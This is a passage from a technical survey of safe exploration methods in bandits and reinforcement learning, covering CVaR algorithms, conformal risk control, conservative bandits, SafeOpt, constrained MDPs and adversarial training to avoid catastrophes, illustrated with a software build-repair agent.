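CVaR regret replaces the gap in average reward with the gap in CVaR. In 2019, Tamkin, Keramati, Dann and Brunskill proposed an optimistic algorithm that keeps it low, called CVaR-UCB. Liang (2021), in *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits*, explains how it works. After n plays of an arm, the observed share of rewards below any given level is within

w = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

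of the true share, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm takes the lowest w share of the arm's observed rewards and replaces them with the highest possible reward. It then computes the CVaR of the altered record and plays the arm with the highest result.

This makes the learner slow to react to rare failures. For a run of a million steps, the regret proof sets δ to one in a trillion. After 10,000 uses of the risky method, w is about 3.8%, so the algorithm replaces the worst 3.8% of the results. These include all of the roughly 100 failures so far, so the method still looks perfect. Some failures stay in the record once w falls below 1%, which takes about 142,000 uses. Ignoring noise, the learner gives up the risky method after about 160,000 uses. The CVaR target prevents none of the 1,600 failures up to that point, but the total is still far below the 10,000 failures from using the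 method throughout.

The tail is hard to estimate because only the worst α share of the results provides direct evidence about it. In 1,000 plays, that share contains about 50 results when α = 5% and only about ten when α = 1%. For a fixed gap in CVaR, the regret bound for CVaR-UCB grows in proportion to 1/α², so it is 25 times higher at 1% than at 5%.

Part of this increase is unavoidable. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) proved that with K arms and T steps, every algorithm has a worst-case CVaR regret of at least order √(KT/α). At α = 1%, this is ten times the corresponding rate for average reward. They also found an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, with an exploration bonus that accounts for variance.

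Higher CVaR regret does not necessarily mean more failures, though. The proof uses arms that fail with probability α or slightly less. For these arms, a difference of x in the failure rate changes the CVaR by x/α, so each unit of CVaR regret corresponds to α additional failures. The number of additional failures in these problems is therefore of order √(αKT), which falls as α gets smaller.

### Thompson sampling for CVaR

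A learner can avoid most of the failures in the example if it makes better use of its data. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) adapts Thompson sampling to CVaR. Its first algorithm, M-CVTS, assumes that the learner knows which rewards each arm can give but not how likely they are. At each step, it uses the results so far to draw a plausible set of probabilities for each arm, computes each arm's CVaR under those probabilities, and plays the arm with the highest CVaR.

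Baudry and colleagues also extended the Lai-Robbins bound to CVaR and proved that M-CVTS matches it as the number of steps grows, so the number of plays of a worse arm still grows with ln T. In the example, the risky method would need a failure rate below about 0.06% to have a higher CVaR than the steady method. Distinguishing its true rate of 1% from 0.06% takes about 730 uses in a million steps, again by an asymptotic estimate, causing about seven failures.

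A second algorithm, B-CVTS, handles continuous rewards with a known upper limit. It adds that limit to each arm's record, randomly weights all the results in it, and computes the CVaR of the weighted results. In simulations with 30 arms and α = 5%, its CVaR regret rose only from 211 after 10,000 steps to 264 after 40,000, while CVaR-UCB's rose from 2,016 to 6,894. In a separate test at α = 1%, the regret of the UCB algorithms was still growing linearly when the test ended.

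Baudry and colleagues also tested B-CVTS on a simulated farming problem, in which the learner chooses one of four dates to plant maize. The third date has the highest average yield, at 3,629 kg per hectare, compared with 3,586 for the fourth. But in the worst 5% of seasons, the fourth date yields 538 kg on average and the third 287, which matters to a farmer who depends on the harvest. The next table gives the CVaR regret at α = 5% after 10,000 simulated seasons. U-UCB is a simpler algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to the observed CVaR. The last row follows from the yields of the four dates.

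| Way of choosing the date | CVaR regret (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|
| B-CVTS | 192 |
| CVaR-UCB | 760 |
| U-UCB | 3,128 |
| Random choice | about 3,200 |

U-UCB did hardly better than chance, even after 10,000 seasons, and a farmer has only a few dozen. Baudry and colleagues recommend extensive testing in simulation before anyone uses such a system for real planting decisions.

Other researchers have applied CVaR to tasks with several steps. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2020), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, aim to find a policy with a high CVaR quickly, while Wang and colleagues limit CVaR regret during learning. In such tasks, the best action depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, so the algorithm by Wang and colleagues tracks this total and uses it to choose actions. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) combines Thompson-style CVaR estimates with an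 exploration bonus in tree search, which plans by simulating possible sequences of actions. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reviews the main risk measures and algorithms for single-step problems.

### Risk from switching between arms

Sani and colleagues measure risk over the whole sequence of rewards in a run, so switching between arms can add to the variance even if each arm is perfectly predictable. They call this exploration risk.

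Their main algorithm, MV-LCB, is a version of UCB1 for mean-variance. For each arm, it subtracts an exploration bonus from the observed mean-variance and plays the arm with the lowest result. Suppose one arm always pays 0, another always pays 1, and ρ is zero. Both arms have zero variance, so the algorithm plays them equally often. The rewards it collects then have a variance of 1/4, however long the run lasts.

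An alternative is to explore for a fixed period and then commit to one arm. In a million-step run with two arms, the version Sani and colleagues analyse explores for about 3,400 steps. Its worst-case regret shrinks as the run gets longer, but it does worse than MV-LCB on easy problems. A company that worries about outages has little reason to avoid switching between harmless methods.

Low variance within a run also does not ensure similar results across runs. A learner that picks one of these two arms at random and keeps playing it has no variance within a run, but half of its runs earn nothing. The heavy regret tails that Fan and Glynn found concern differences between runs, so a risk-averse ranking of arms does not remove them.

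### Holding the failure rate at a target

An operator may find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate than to choose α or ρ. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps the average loss close to a chosen target by adjusting a single setting, λ, which controls how much risk the agent takes.

For example, the agent might give each build a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is below λ, it uses a new repair method that can cause outages. Otherwise, it uses a proven method that never does. At λ = 0 it always uses the proven method, and at λ = 1 it uses the new one on nearly every build. After each build, the agent updates the setting:

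λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (r − ℓ_t)

where r is the target failure rate, η is the step size, and the loss ℓ_t is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. With r = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a failure lowers λ by 0.0495 and a build without a failure raises it by 0.0005. It therefore takes 99 clean builds to offset one failure.

The bound on failures follows from adding up these changes. If F is the number of failures in T builds, then

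λ_{T+1} = λ_1 + η × (r × T − F)

and solving for F gives

F = r × T + (λ_1 − λ_{T+1}) / η

F can therefore be large only if the final value of λ is very low. But at λ = 0 or below, the agent no longer causes failures, so λ rises again. A single failure from just above 0 can take λ down by at most η. The final λ is therefore never below −η, and the number of failures is at most

F ≤ r × T + λ_1 / η + 1

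With a 1% target, 10,000 builds, a step size of 0.05 and a starting value of 1, this is 100 + 20 + 1 = 121 failures.

The limit of 121 failures holds even if an opponent chooses the most difficult builds, so the builds need not be independent or resemble past ones. It also holds if the risk score is inaccurate, although a poor score will make the agent use the proven method on many builds where the new one would have worked.

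The proof requires the most cautious setting to be safe. In the general version, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that if λ stays at or below some safe value for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. This allows for systems that cannot become safe immediately, such as a moving robot that needs time to change course. The last term of the bound is then K instead of 1, and λ_1 is replaced by the distance between the starting value and the safe value.

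The choice of step size and starting value affects both the bound and how quickly the agent becomes bolder.

| Step size | Starting λ | Failures allowed in 10,000 builds | Clean builds needed to go from λ = 0 to λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 103 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 121 | 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 301 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 101 | 2,000 |

Starting at λ = 0 removes most of the additional failures, but the agent rarely uses the new method at first. A large step size also tightens the bound, but with a step size of 0.5, two or three failures are enough to make the agent fully cautious.

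Since λ rises after every clean build, the agent gets bolder until it fails on about 1% of builds, the target rate, unless even its boldest setting fails less often. This is reasonable if 1% is acceptable, but a company that sets a generous target as a precaution will probably get that many failures.

### Experiments with calibrated failure rates

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items from a conveyor belt, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. At higher speeds the robot attempts more grasps, but a larger share of them fail. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, their method kept the average failure rate within the target, while a UCB algorithm that maximised successful grasps exceeded it.

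One would expect this from an algorithm with low regret. Under the simulation's formulas, the robot makes the most successful grasps at full speed, averaging 8 per step even though 20% of its attempts fail. At the speed where 5% fail, it averages 4.75. The limit on failures therefore reduces the number of successful grasps by about 40%.

In a second test, a simulated robot crossed a busy area using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With three of the four step sizes, the calibrated robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A robot that ignored pedestrians took about 9 seconds but collided with someone, and a very cautious robot never arrived. With the smallest step size, the calibrated robot met the target with an average distance of 3.3 metres but still had a collision, which a target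 for average distance does not rule out.

The third test used a simulated stock trader with a yearly loss limit of 25%. The method kept losses within the limit whether the trader's predictions were useful or misleading. Returns were good only when the predictions were useful, because the guarantee covers only losses.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) found that violation rates closely matched their targets in tests with language-model agents.

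### Limits of calibration

The agent can respond only to failures that someone records. If the company notices only half of all outages, the bound of 121 applies to the recorded ones, and the true number could be about 242. Late reports also weaken the guarantee. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024), which applies the method to groups of agents, notes that an agent observes the true outcome only after a delay. If reports arrive 200 builds late, up to about 200 more failures can happen before the agent reacts, raising the limit from 121 to about 321.

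The bound also allows failures to cluster. After 9,000 clean builds, λ would have risen from 1 to 5.5, and it would take 112 failures in a row to bring it down to the safe level. The company can prevent this by capping λ at 1, which leaves the bound of 121 intact. The longest possible run of failures is then 21, which may still be too many if they all happen on the same afternoon.

With losses of 0 or 1, a five-minute outage counts as much as one that lasts all day. Lekeufack and colleagues allow any loss between 0 and 1, so the company could score each outage by its severity. The limit would then equal 121 of the worst outages, or 1,210 that are a tenth as severe. The company would need to know how bad the worst outage could be. Scoring by severity also does not help with catastrophes, because the first one may happen before λ has changed.

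The most cautious setting may not be safe either. In the pedestrian test, a robot that used a different method sometimes stopped completely, and people walked into it. If the company's proven repair method fails on 2% of builds, no value of λ can meet a 1% target. λ will keep falling, and the agent will continue to fail at twice the target rate.

Very low targets are a problem even when all these conditions hold. Suppose the company allows one outage in 100,000 builds. Over 10,000 builds, that target amounts to 0.1 outages, but the bound allows about 21 with the same step size and starting value. The bound guarantees an average within twice the target only after about 2.1 million builds. A step size of 1 would lower the bound for 10,000 builds to about two outages. But a single outage would then lower λ from 1 to almost 0, and restoring it would take about 100,000 clean builds.

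Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that chooses λ before deployment, using test cases that resemble the real ones. It picks the boldest setting whose average loss on n test cases is at most r − (1 − r)/n. For a 1% target, this limit is negative with fewer than 99 cases, so even a setting that never fails would not pass. For a target of one in 100,000, the company would need at least 99,999 cases, in line with the roughly 1/p trials needed to learn about a failure rate of p. It would also need to know what would have happened in each case under different settings, which usually requires a simulator.

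## Keeping exploration within a known safe baseline

A company that already has an acceptable way of repairing builds can limit an agent's exploration in advance, instead of waiting for a failure to make the agent more cautious. The existing method serves as a baseline policy that the agent can always fall back on, and the agent tries something new only when a bad result would be tolerable.

### Conservative bandits

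Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They require that, after every step t,

μ_{I_1} + … + μ_{I_t} ≥ (1 − α) × μ_0 × t

where I_s is the arm the learner plays at step s, μ_0 is the baseline's average reward and α is the share of that reward the company is willing to lose.

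Suppose the company's current repair method, the baseline, earns an average of 0.5 per build and α is 0.1. The agent then has to average at least 0.45. Each use of the baseline earns 0.05 more than this, and the agent adds this known margin, called the slack, to a budget. If a new method earns nothing, each trial takes 0.45 out of the budget.

The simplest plan is to use the baseline until the budget covers the worst-case regret of a UCB algorithm, and then run that algorithm without restrictions. If the worst-case regret over a million builds is 10,000, the agent has to use the baseline for the first 200,000 builds.

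Wu and colleagues propose a more flexible algorithm, Conservative UCB. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each new arm, it computes an upper and a lower limit for the average reward. These are the observed mean plus or minus √(ψ/n), where n is the number of plays so far. One valid choice is ψ = 2 ln(Kn³/δ), where K is the number of new arms. Since average rewards cannot be negative in this model, the lower limit is never below zero.
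2. It selects the arm with the highest upper limit, as an ordinary UCB algorithm would.
3. It estimates the budget pessimistically, using the lower limits for all past plays of new arms and for the play it is considering.
4. If this estimate is zero or more, it plays the selected arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true averages always lie within these limits, and then the agent never breaks the constraint.

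At first the agent knows nothing about a new method, so it has to assume a reward of zero and needs nine baseline builds to offset each trial. If the method works well, its lower limit rises as results come in. Once that limit exceeds 0.45, each further use adds to the estimated budget, and the agent soon no longer needs the baseline.

Over n steps, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

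√(nKL) + KL / (αμ_0)

where L is the value of ψ for n plays, which grows logarithmically. The first term is the usual worst-case regret of UCB. The second is the additional cost of caution, and it is inversely proportional to the slack αμ_0. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a worst-case regret of order K/(αμ_0), even if it has to satisfy the constraint only at the end of the run.

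The next table shows the drawback for one new method that earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. The figures come from applying the algorithm's rule with δ = 0.01 and ignoring noise.

| Share of baseline reward the agent may lose | Slack per build | Baseline builds needed in total | Regret from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 550 | 55 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1,590 | 160 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 4,000 | 400 |
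| 1% | 0.005 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

The proven limits are much higher. For a million builds, the theorem limits uses of the baseline to about 110,600 at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.01 the limit is more than a million, so it has no effect.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a baseline that earned 0.5, one better arm that earned 0.6 and three worse arms that earned 0.4. With α = 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. It also must be given the baseline's average reward, whereas Conservative UCB can estimate it during the run with only slightly higher regret.

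### Reducing the cost of caution

Much of the extra regret comes from pessimistic estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget, and its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB.

A real agent cannot see the true budget, but it can estimate it better than Conservative UCB does, which adds up a separate worst case for every past play. Garcelon and colleagues instead start from the rewards the agent has collected and subtract a single allowance for chance. They also let the agent choose the most promising arm among all those the budget allows, whereas Conservative UCB considers only the top arm and the baseline.

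The algorithms were compared on 70 simulated problems with ten arms, a million steps and α = 0.05. On the problem where the proposed method helped least, the better budget estimate reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice of arms by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Regret also fell by more than half in a test with real ratings of 40 jokes, where the learner had to learn a new user's taste.

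A company could reduce the cost further by checking the total only at fixed intervals, such as once a month. Between checks, the total can then miss the limit, as long as the agent could still meet it by using the baseline until the next check. If checks can come at any time, the agent has to meet the limit at every step.

### Contexts and changing situations

The best repair may depend on the build's size or programming language. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of features and assumes that its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so trying one action also provides information about others. The agent keeps a set of plausible weights and takes the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights in the set.

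In this setting, Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the agent uses the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. They simulated 100 actions with four features each and used the tenth-best action as the baseline. Across 1,000 runs, the conservative algorithm never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 steps. The ordinary algorithm broke it on a significant share of steps, especially when α was small. After a longer initial phase with the baseline, the conservative algorithm's performance approached that of the ordinary one.

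Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that, in reinforcement learning, an action can be harmless in itself but lead to a situation in which it is hard to do well. For example, a quick repair might pass today's tests but leave the code in a state where even the baseline method often fails. Returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the budget right away.

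Their algorithm therefore evaluates whole policies. It finds the most promising policy, pessimistically estimates the reward it would earn during its next period of use, and runs it only if the total reward since the start, including this estimate, would stay close enough to what the baseline would have earned. The number of steps on the baseline can grow as fast as √T, which is much faster than in the bandit problems above.

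Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated warehouse that holds six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per month on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. In the first 15,000 months, the conservative algorithm never broke the constraint, while the ordinary algorithm often did when α was small.

The proof assumes that every policy eventually leads from any situation to any other. The agent can then always recover, so the guarantee does not cover irreversible harm such as a deleted customer database.

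### A saved budget can pay for many failures

A cumulative budget protects total reward, so past good results can offset a series of failures now. Suppose the agent uses the baseline for 1,000 builds, and the company then adds a new method that never works. With a slack of 0.05 per build, the agent has accumulated 50 in slack. Each failed repair uses up 0.45, so the agent can fail 111 times in a row and stay within the budget.

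Conservative UCB would use all of this allowance. With δ = 0.01, its upper limit for the new method is still about 0.58 after 111 failures, above the baseline's 0.5, so it keeps selecting the new method until the allowance runs out. With a larger allowance, it would stop after about 160 failures, when the upper limit falls below 0.5.

The company could cap the budget. A cap of 5 would limit the agent to 11 failures in a row, but the agent would also learn more slowly about methods that start badly.

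The constraint also applies to average rewards, so it does not restrict an arm that has a high average but sometimes fails badly. In the earlier example, if the outage-free method A is the baseline, method B adds to the budget on average despite its outages. Once the agent has good estimates, it can use B on every build without violating the constraint.

### Safety limits at every step

A stricter approach requires every action to be safe. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires the expected reward at each step to stay above a threshold with high probability. The learner starts with one arm known to be safe and explores by combining safe arms with exploratory ones.

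Such combinations make sense when the company can try a new option on a small scale. For example, the agent could install a new configuration on some servers and keep the old one on the rest. Suppose the old configuration earns a reward of 0.5, the new one might earn nothing, and the threshold is 0.45. If the reward changes in proportion to the share of servers, the agent can safely use the new configuration on up to 10% of them.

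But a smaller trial provides less information. If the new configuration runs on 10% of the servers, its effect on the total reward is a tenth as large. If the random variation in the total stays the same, the agent needs about 100 times as many trials to measure the effect equally well. Halving the slack halves the share of servers and so quadruples the number of trials needed.

The learner can take bolder actions as its safe set grows. Khezeli and Bitar prove a regret bound of order √T ln T, which is close to the usual rate.

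The limit can also apply to a quantity other than the reward, such as the load on a server. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, studies the case where this quantity depends on the same unknown weights as the reward. Its regret bound depends on where the best action lies in the safe set, as *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) notes. The 2020 paper adapts its own algorithm to the same setting, with regret of order √T ln T.

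*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) found that Thompson sampling can obey linear safety limits at every step with the same order of regret as without them. It also reports that Thompson sampling's random choices expand the safe set better than UCB-based methods do. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) is a more recent paper on the subject.

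### Expanding a safe set with SafeOpt

Performance is often not a weighted sum of features. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for problems where similar settings have similar effects. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the operator has to provide at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that performance can change per unit of distance between two settings.

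For example, suppose performance must stay at 0.5 or above and can change by at most 0.1 per unit change in the setting. If measurements show that performance at setting 10 is at least 0.8, all settings from 7 to 13 must be safe, because a drop of 0.3 would take at least three units. If measurements show only that performance there is at least 0.52, the agent can certify only settings within 0.2 units of 10 as safe.

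SafeOpt models the unknown performance with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. It then repeats these steps:

1. It uses the lower limits on performance and the Lipschitz constant to update the set of safe settings.
2. Within that set, it finds the settings that could still be the best.
3. It also finds the expanders, which are safe settings where a good result would prove further settings safe.
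4. From these two groups, it tries the setting with the most uncertain performance.

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. The paper's method expands it only towards settings that might be the best.

No method of this kind can guarantee finding the best setting overall. If an unsafe region separates the best setting from the starting point, the agent can reach that setting only by crossing the region or making a jump that it cannot certify as safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as finding the best setting that an algorithm can safely reach from its starting point.

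*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, where a bad setting can cause a crash. The search starts from settings already known to be safe. Because the Lipschitz constant is hard to specify, this version uses only the statistical model to decide which other settings are safe. It often tests settings near the edge of the safe set, where uncertainty is usually highest.

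*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once. For example, a robot can search for fast movements under separate limits on its speed and its distance from a wall.

The guarantees depend on the assumed smoothness. If performance in the example can really change by 0.2 per unit, it could be as low as 0.2 at setting 13, although the algorithm has certified that setting as safe. Smoothness can be particularly hard to assume for software, because changing one character in a configuration file may have no effect or may stop the whole system.

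### Arms that have nothing in common

An agent choosing between unrelated repair methods has no similar settings to learn from, so it cannot prove that a new method is safe without using it. If the safety limit applies to every use, the agent can never try the new method. For this reason, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama accept some unsafe plays. Their algorithm treats each arm as safe until the evidence shows otherwise.

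Chen and colleagues compare their approach with that of Pacchiano and others (2021), which applies the limit to the probabilities of playing each arm. The 2021 approach has the same weakness as a limit on total harm. If the baseline causes harm on 1% of builds and the limit is 5%, the agent can use, on about 4% of builds, a method that always causes harm.

In a 50,000-step simulation where the best plan was to play a single safe arm throughout, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues played the unsafe arm about 550 times. The probability-based algorithm and another that limited only total risk each played it at least 8,000 times. Those two algorithms search over all possible mixtures of arms and therefore explore much more.

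Chen and colleagues also ran simulations based on a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. They set the highest acceptable infection rate at 21%.

| Dose | Patients who responded | Patients with infections | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | yes |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | no |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | yes |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | yes |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | no |

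Over 50,000 simulated patients, the leading term of their bound allows about 880 unsafe doses, and the methods they analysed stayed well below this. The versions that used Thompson sampling did best.

Small differences in risk are much harder to detect. If the limit were 20%, the 150 mg dose would exceed it by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would then take about 100,000 patients for this dose to fall below roughly a third of all treatments. They argue that in such cases, the size of a violation matters more than the number of violations.

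### Constrained Markov decision processes

When actions affect later situations, researchers usually describe safety with a constrained Markov decision process. In this model, the agent moves between situations, called states, and each action brings a reward and a cost. The agent has to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit τ.

Many learning algorithms for this problem have regret of order √K over K episodes but also exceed the cost limit τ by a total of order √K. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* how to avoid any violation with high probability if the agent knows a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below τ. The slack is τ − c⁰.

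Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. It uses the safe policy until even a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. After that, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. The main term of the regret bound is of order

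H³ √(S³AK) / (τ − c⁰)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the slack doubles this term. It also quadruples another term of the bound, which does not grow with K apart from logarithmic factors.

The wait before the agent can explore also gets longer. Suppose each episode is a single build, the baseline causes an outage on 1% of builds and the limit is 2%. With two methods, one kind of build and δ = 0.05, applying the rule without noise gives a wait of about 3.2 million builds, so the agent would never try the other method in a run of a million builds. If the baseline rate were 10% and the limit 20%, the wait would be about 32,000 builds. In this example, the wait is inversely proportional to the square of the slack.

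If the agent knows that a safe policy with cost c⁰ exists but not which policy it is, Liu and colleagues' algorithm can still keep the total violation below a fixed amount, however long the run. But episodes with low costs can offset episodes with high ones in this total.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi et al., 2024) does not allow such offsetting, because it counts only the excess in each episode. If some policy satisfies the limits but the agent does not know which, the goal is to keep the total excess growing more slowly than the number of episodes. To satisfy the limits in every episode, the agent has to know a strictly safe policy and its costs. Stradi and colleagues argue that a "do-nothing" policy often meets this requirement. For the repair agent, this might mean leaving a failed build as it is, but doing nothing is not safe for a robot in a moving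 crowd.

### What the agent has to know in advance

The methods make different assumptions, but all those that stay within a limit while learning need a safe starting point and some slack.

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Effect of halving the slack |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | a baseline arm and the lowest possible average reward | the bound on the cost of caution doubles |
| Combining safe and new actions | one safe action, and rewards or costs that are linear | each new action needs about four times as many trials |
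| SafeOpt | one safe setting and how fast performance can change | the agent can certify settings only half as far away |
| OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy and its expected cost | the main term of the regret bound doubles |

A long record with the baseline can show how much it earns on average, but may not show how far its rate of rare failures is below the allowed limit. Suppose the limit is one outage in 10,000 builds. By the rule of three, 30,000 builds without an outage show with 95% confidence that the baseline meets the limit, but not that its outage rate is any lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most half the limit, the company needs about 60,000 builds without an outage.

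The agent also has to know how bad a single trial can be. Conservative UCB needs only nine baseline builds before a trial because it assumes that the average reward cannot be below zero. If an outage reduces the reward by 500 and a new method might cause one every time, the first trial could lose about 500. With a slack of 0.05 per build, the agent needs about 10,000 baseline builds to offset that loss. If the possible harm has no limit, no number of baseline builds is enough, and the agent has to abstain or ask for help.

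### Expected cost and actual outcomes

An algorithm with zero constraint violation can still cause many failures, because "zero" refers to the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. In the example with a limit of 2%, a policy that causes outages on exactly 2% of builds satisfies the constraint in every episode, but it would cause about 20,000 outages over a million builds.

The limit cannot apply to actual results when those results are random, as Garcelon and colleagues explain in their work on reinforcement learning, because even the best policy can have bad luck and fall behind the baseline. Allowing for bad luck would require an extra margin of order √t after t steps, so the limit would loosen as the run went on.

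The constraint can hold for the rewards the agent actually receives if the baseline always earns the same amount and no reward is negative. Wu and colleagues study this case when an opponent may choose the rewards of the new arms. The agent tries a new arm only if its total reward would stay high enough even if that arm returned zero. But the bound on the extra regret from caution grows as 1/(αμ_0)² instead of 1/(αμ_0). For a slack αμ_0 of 0.05, that factor is 400 instead of 20. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

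Setting the limit on expected cost to zero would also rule out failures, since costs cannot be negative and any possible failure would make the expected cost positive. But no policy could then have an expected cost strictly below the limit, so there would be no slack and the guarantee for OptPess-LP would not apply. The methods that explore by using slack therefore need a limit that permits some expected cost.

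*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods that aim to keep an agent within a safety limit at every step. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) applies this approach to agents that learn while in use. It assumes that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so chance cannot cause a violation. The method draws on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory technique for finding the states from which a system can still avoid danger.

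*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero because any positive limit explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour. It aims to produce a policy that is safe after training. It assumes that training takes place in a simulation or another controlled environment, where the agent can violate the limit without doing real harm.

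## Learning about catastrophes in simulation

If a trial could do unlimited harm, no record of good results with a baseline policy can offset that harm. But the agent may be able to make the same mistake in a simulation, where it does no damage. The software company could copy its systems to a test environment, fill the database with invented customers and let the agent try new repair methods there. If a method overwrites the test database, the company restores the data and the agent learns to avoid that method.

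A rare catastrophe is just as rare in an accurate simulation of ordinary builds as in real use. To learn about catastrophes in simulation, the agent has to encounter dangerous builds much more often than it would in normal work, so a person or a program has to find them.

### An adversary that searches for catastrophes

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle, such as a quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic, so training can begin before the first real episode. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, and a single catastrophe counts as total failure.

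Daniel Ziegler gives a similar reason for training in advance in a 2022 AXRP interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Careful oversight may involve running the AI system many times or consulting many people, which is too slow to do for every decision in real use. The system then has to be right every time, or nearly every time, without that help.

Christiano's problem is easy if the designer has unlimited access to the oracle. Before each episode, the designer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, the designer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The number of added transcripts is at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But the search is too large to carry out. If the agent can see any of ten things at each of 50 steps,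 there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to check.

Christiano therefore replaces the search with a second learner, the adversary, which acts as the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. The agent trains on each game it loses, and the adversary trains on both its wins and its losses. The agent starts a real episode only after N games in a row without a catastrophe. This is a form of adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs chosen to make it fail.

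Surviving N games is weak evidence if N is small, as is a short record of clean builds. But playing more games does not help if the adversary never produces the situation that causes the catastrophe. Christiano writes that the approach has serious problems and probably cannot work alone, but could be combined with other techniques.

According to a report recorded by BlueDot Narrated, Redwood Research later tried adversarial training with three kinds of adversary: people without special tools, an automatic paraphraser, and people with a tool that helped them rewrite text. Training made the system more robust to all three without reducing its performance on ordinary inputs, but this does not show how well it would handle a different kind of adversary.

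### Removing the risk tolerance from the trial count

*Online Learning 2*, a post that describes an idea by the researcher Jessica Taylor, turns simulated failure into a bandit problem. The learner first has an exploration phase in which catastrophes are harmless. It then has to choose one arm to use from then on. For input x and arm i, the payoff is

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i) / τ

where R is the reward, between 0 and b, C is the risk of a catastrophe, between 0 and 1, and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe cancels out a million units of reward.

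A standard algorithm called Median Elimination, which repeatedly discards the worse half of the arms, could solve this problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds an arm whose average payoff is within ε of the best. But the payoffs range from −1/τ to b, and the number of trials it needs is of order

K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

where K is the number of arms. The square appears because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Making the tolerance ten times stricter therefore requires about 100 times as many trials.

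Taylor's idea is to draw some of the inputs from a guess about where the danger lies. Let p be the distribution of inputs in real use. For each arm i there is also a risk distribution q_i, which shows how likely each input is given that the arm has caused a catastrophe. The learner does not know q_i but has a guess g_i, which must contain a grain of truth. This means that for some known number a,

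g_i(x) ≥ q_i(x) / a

for every input x. With a = 10, the guess may underrate each dangerous input by at most a factor of ten.

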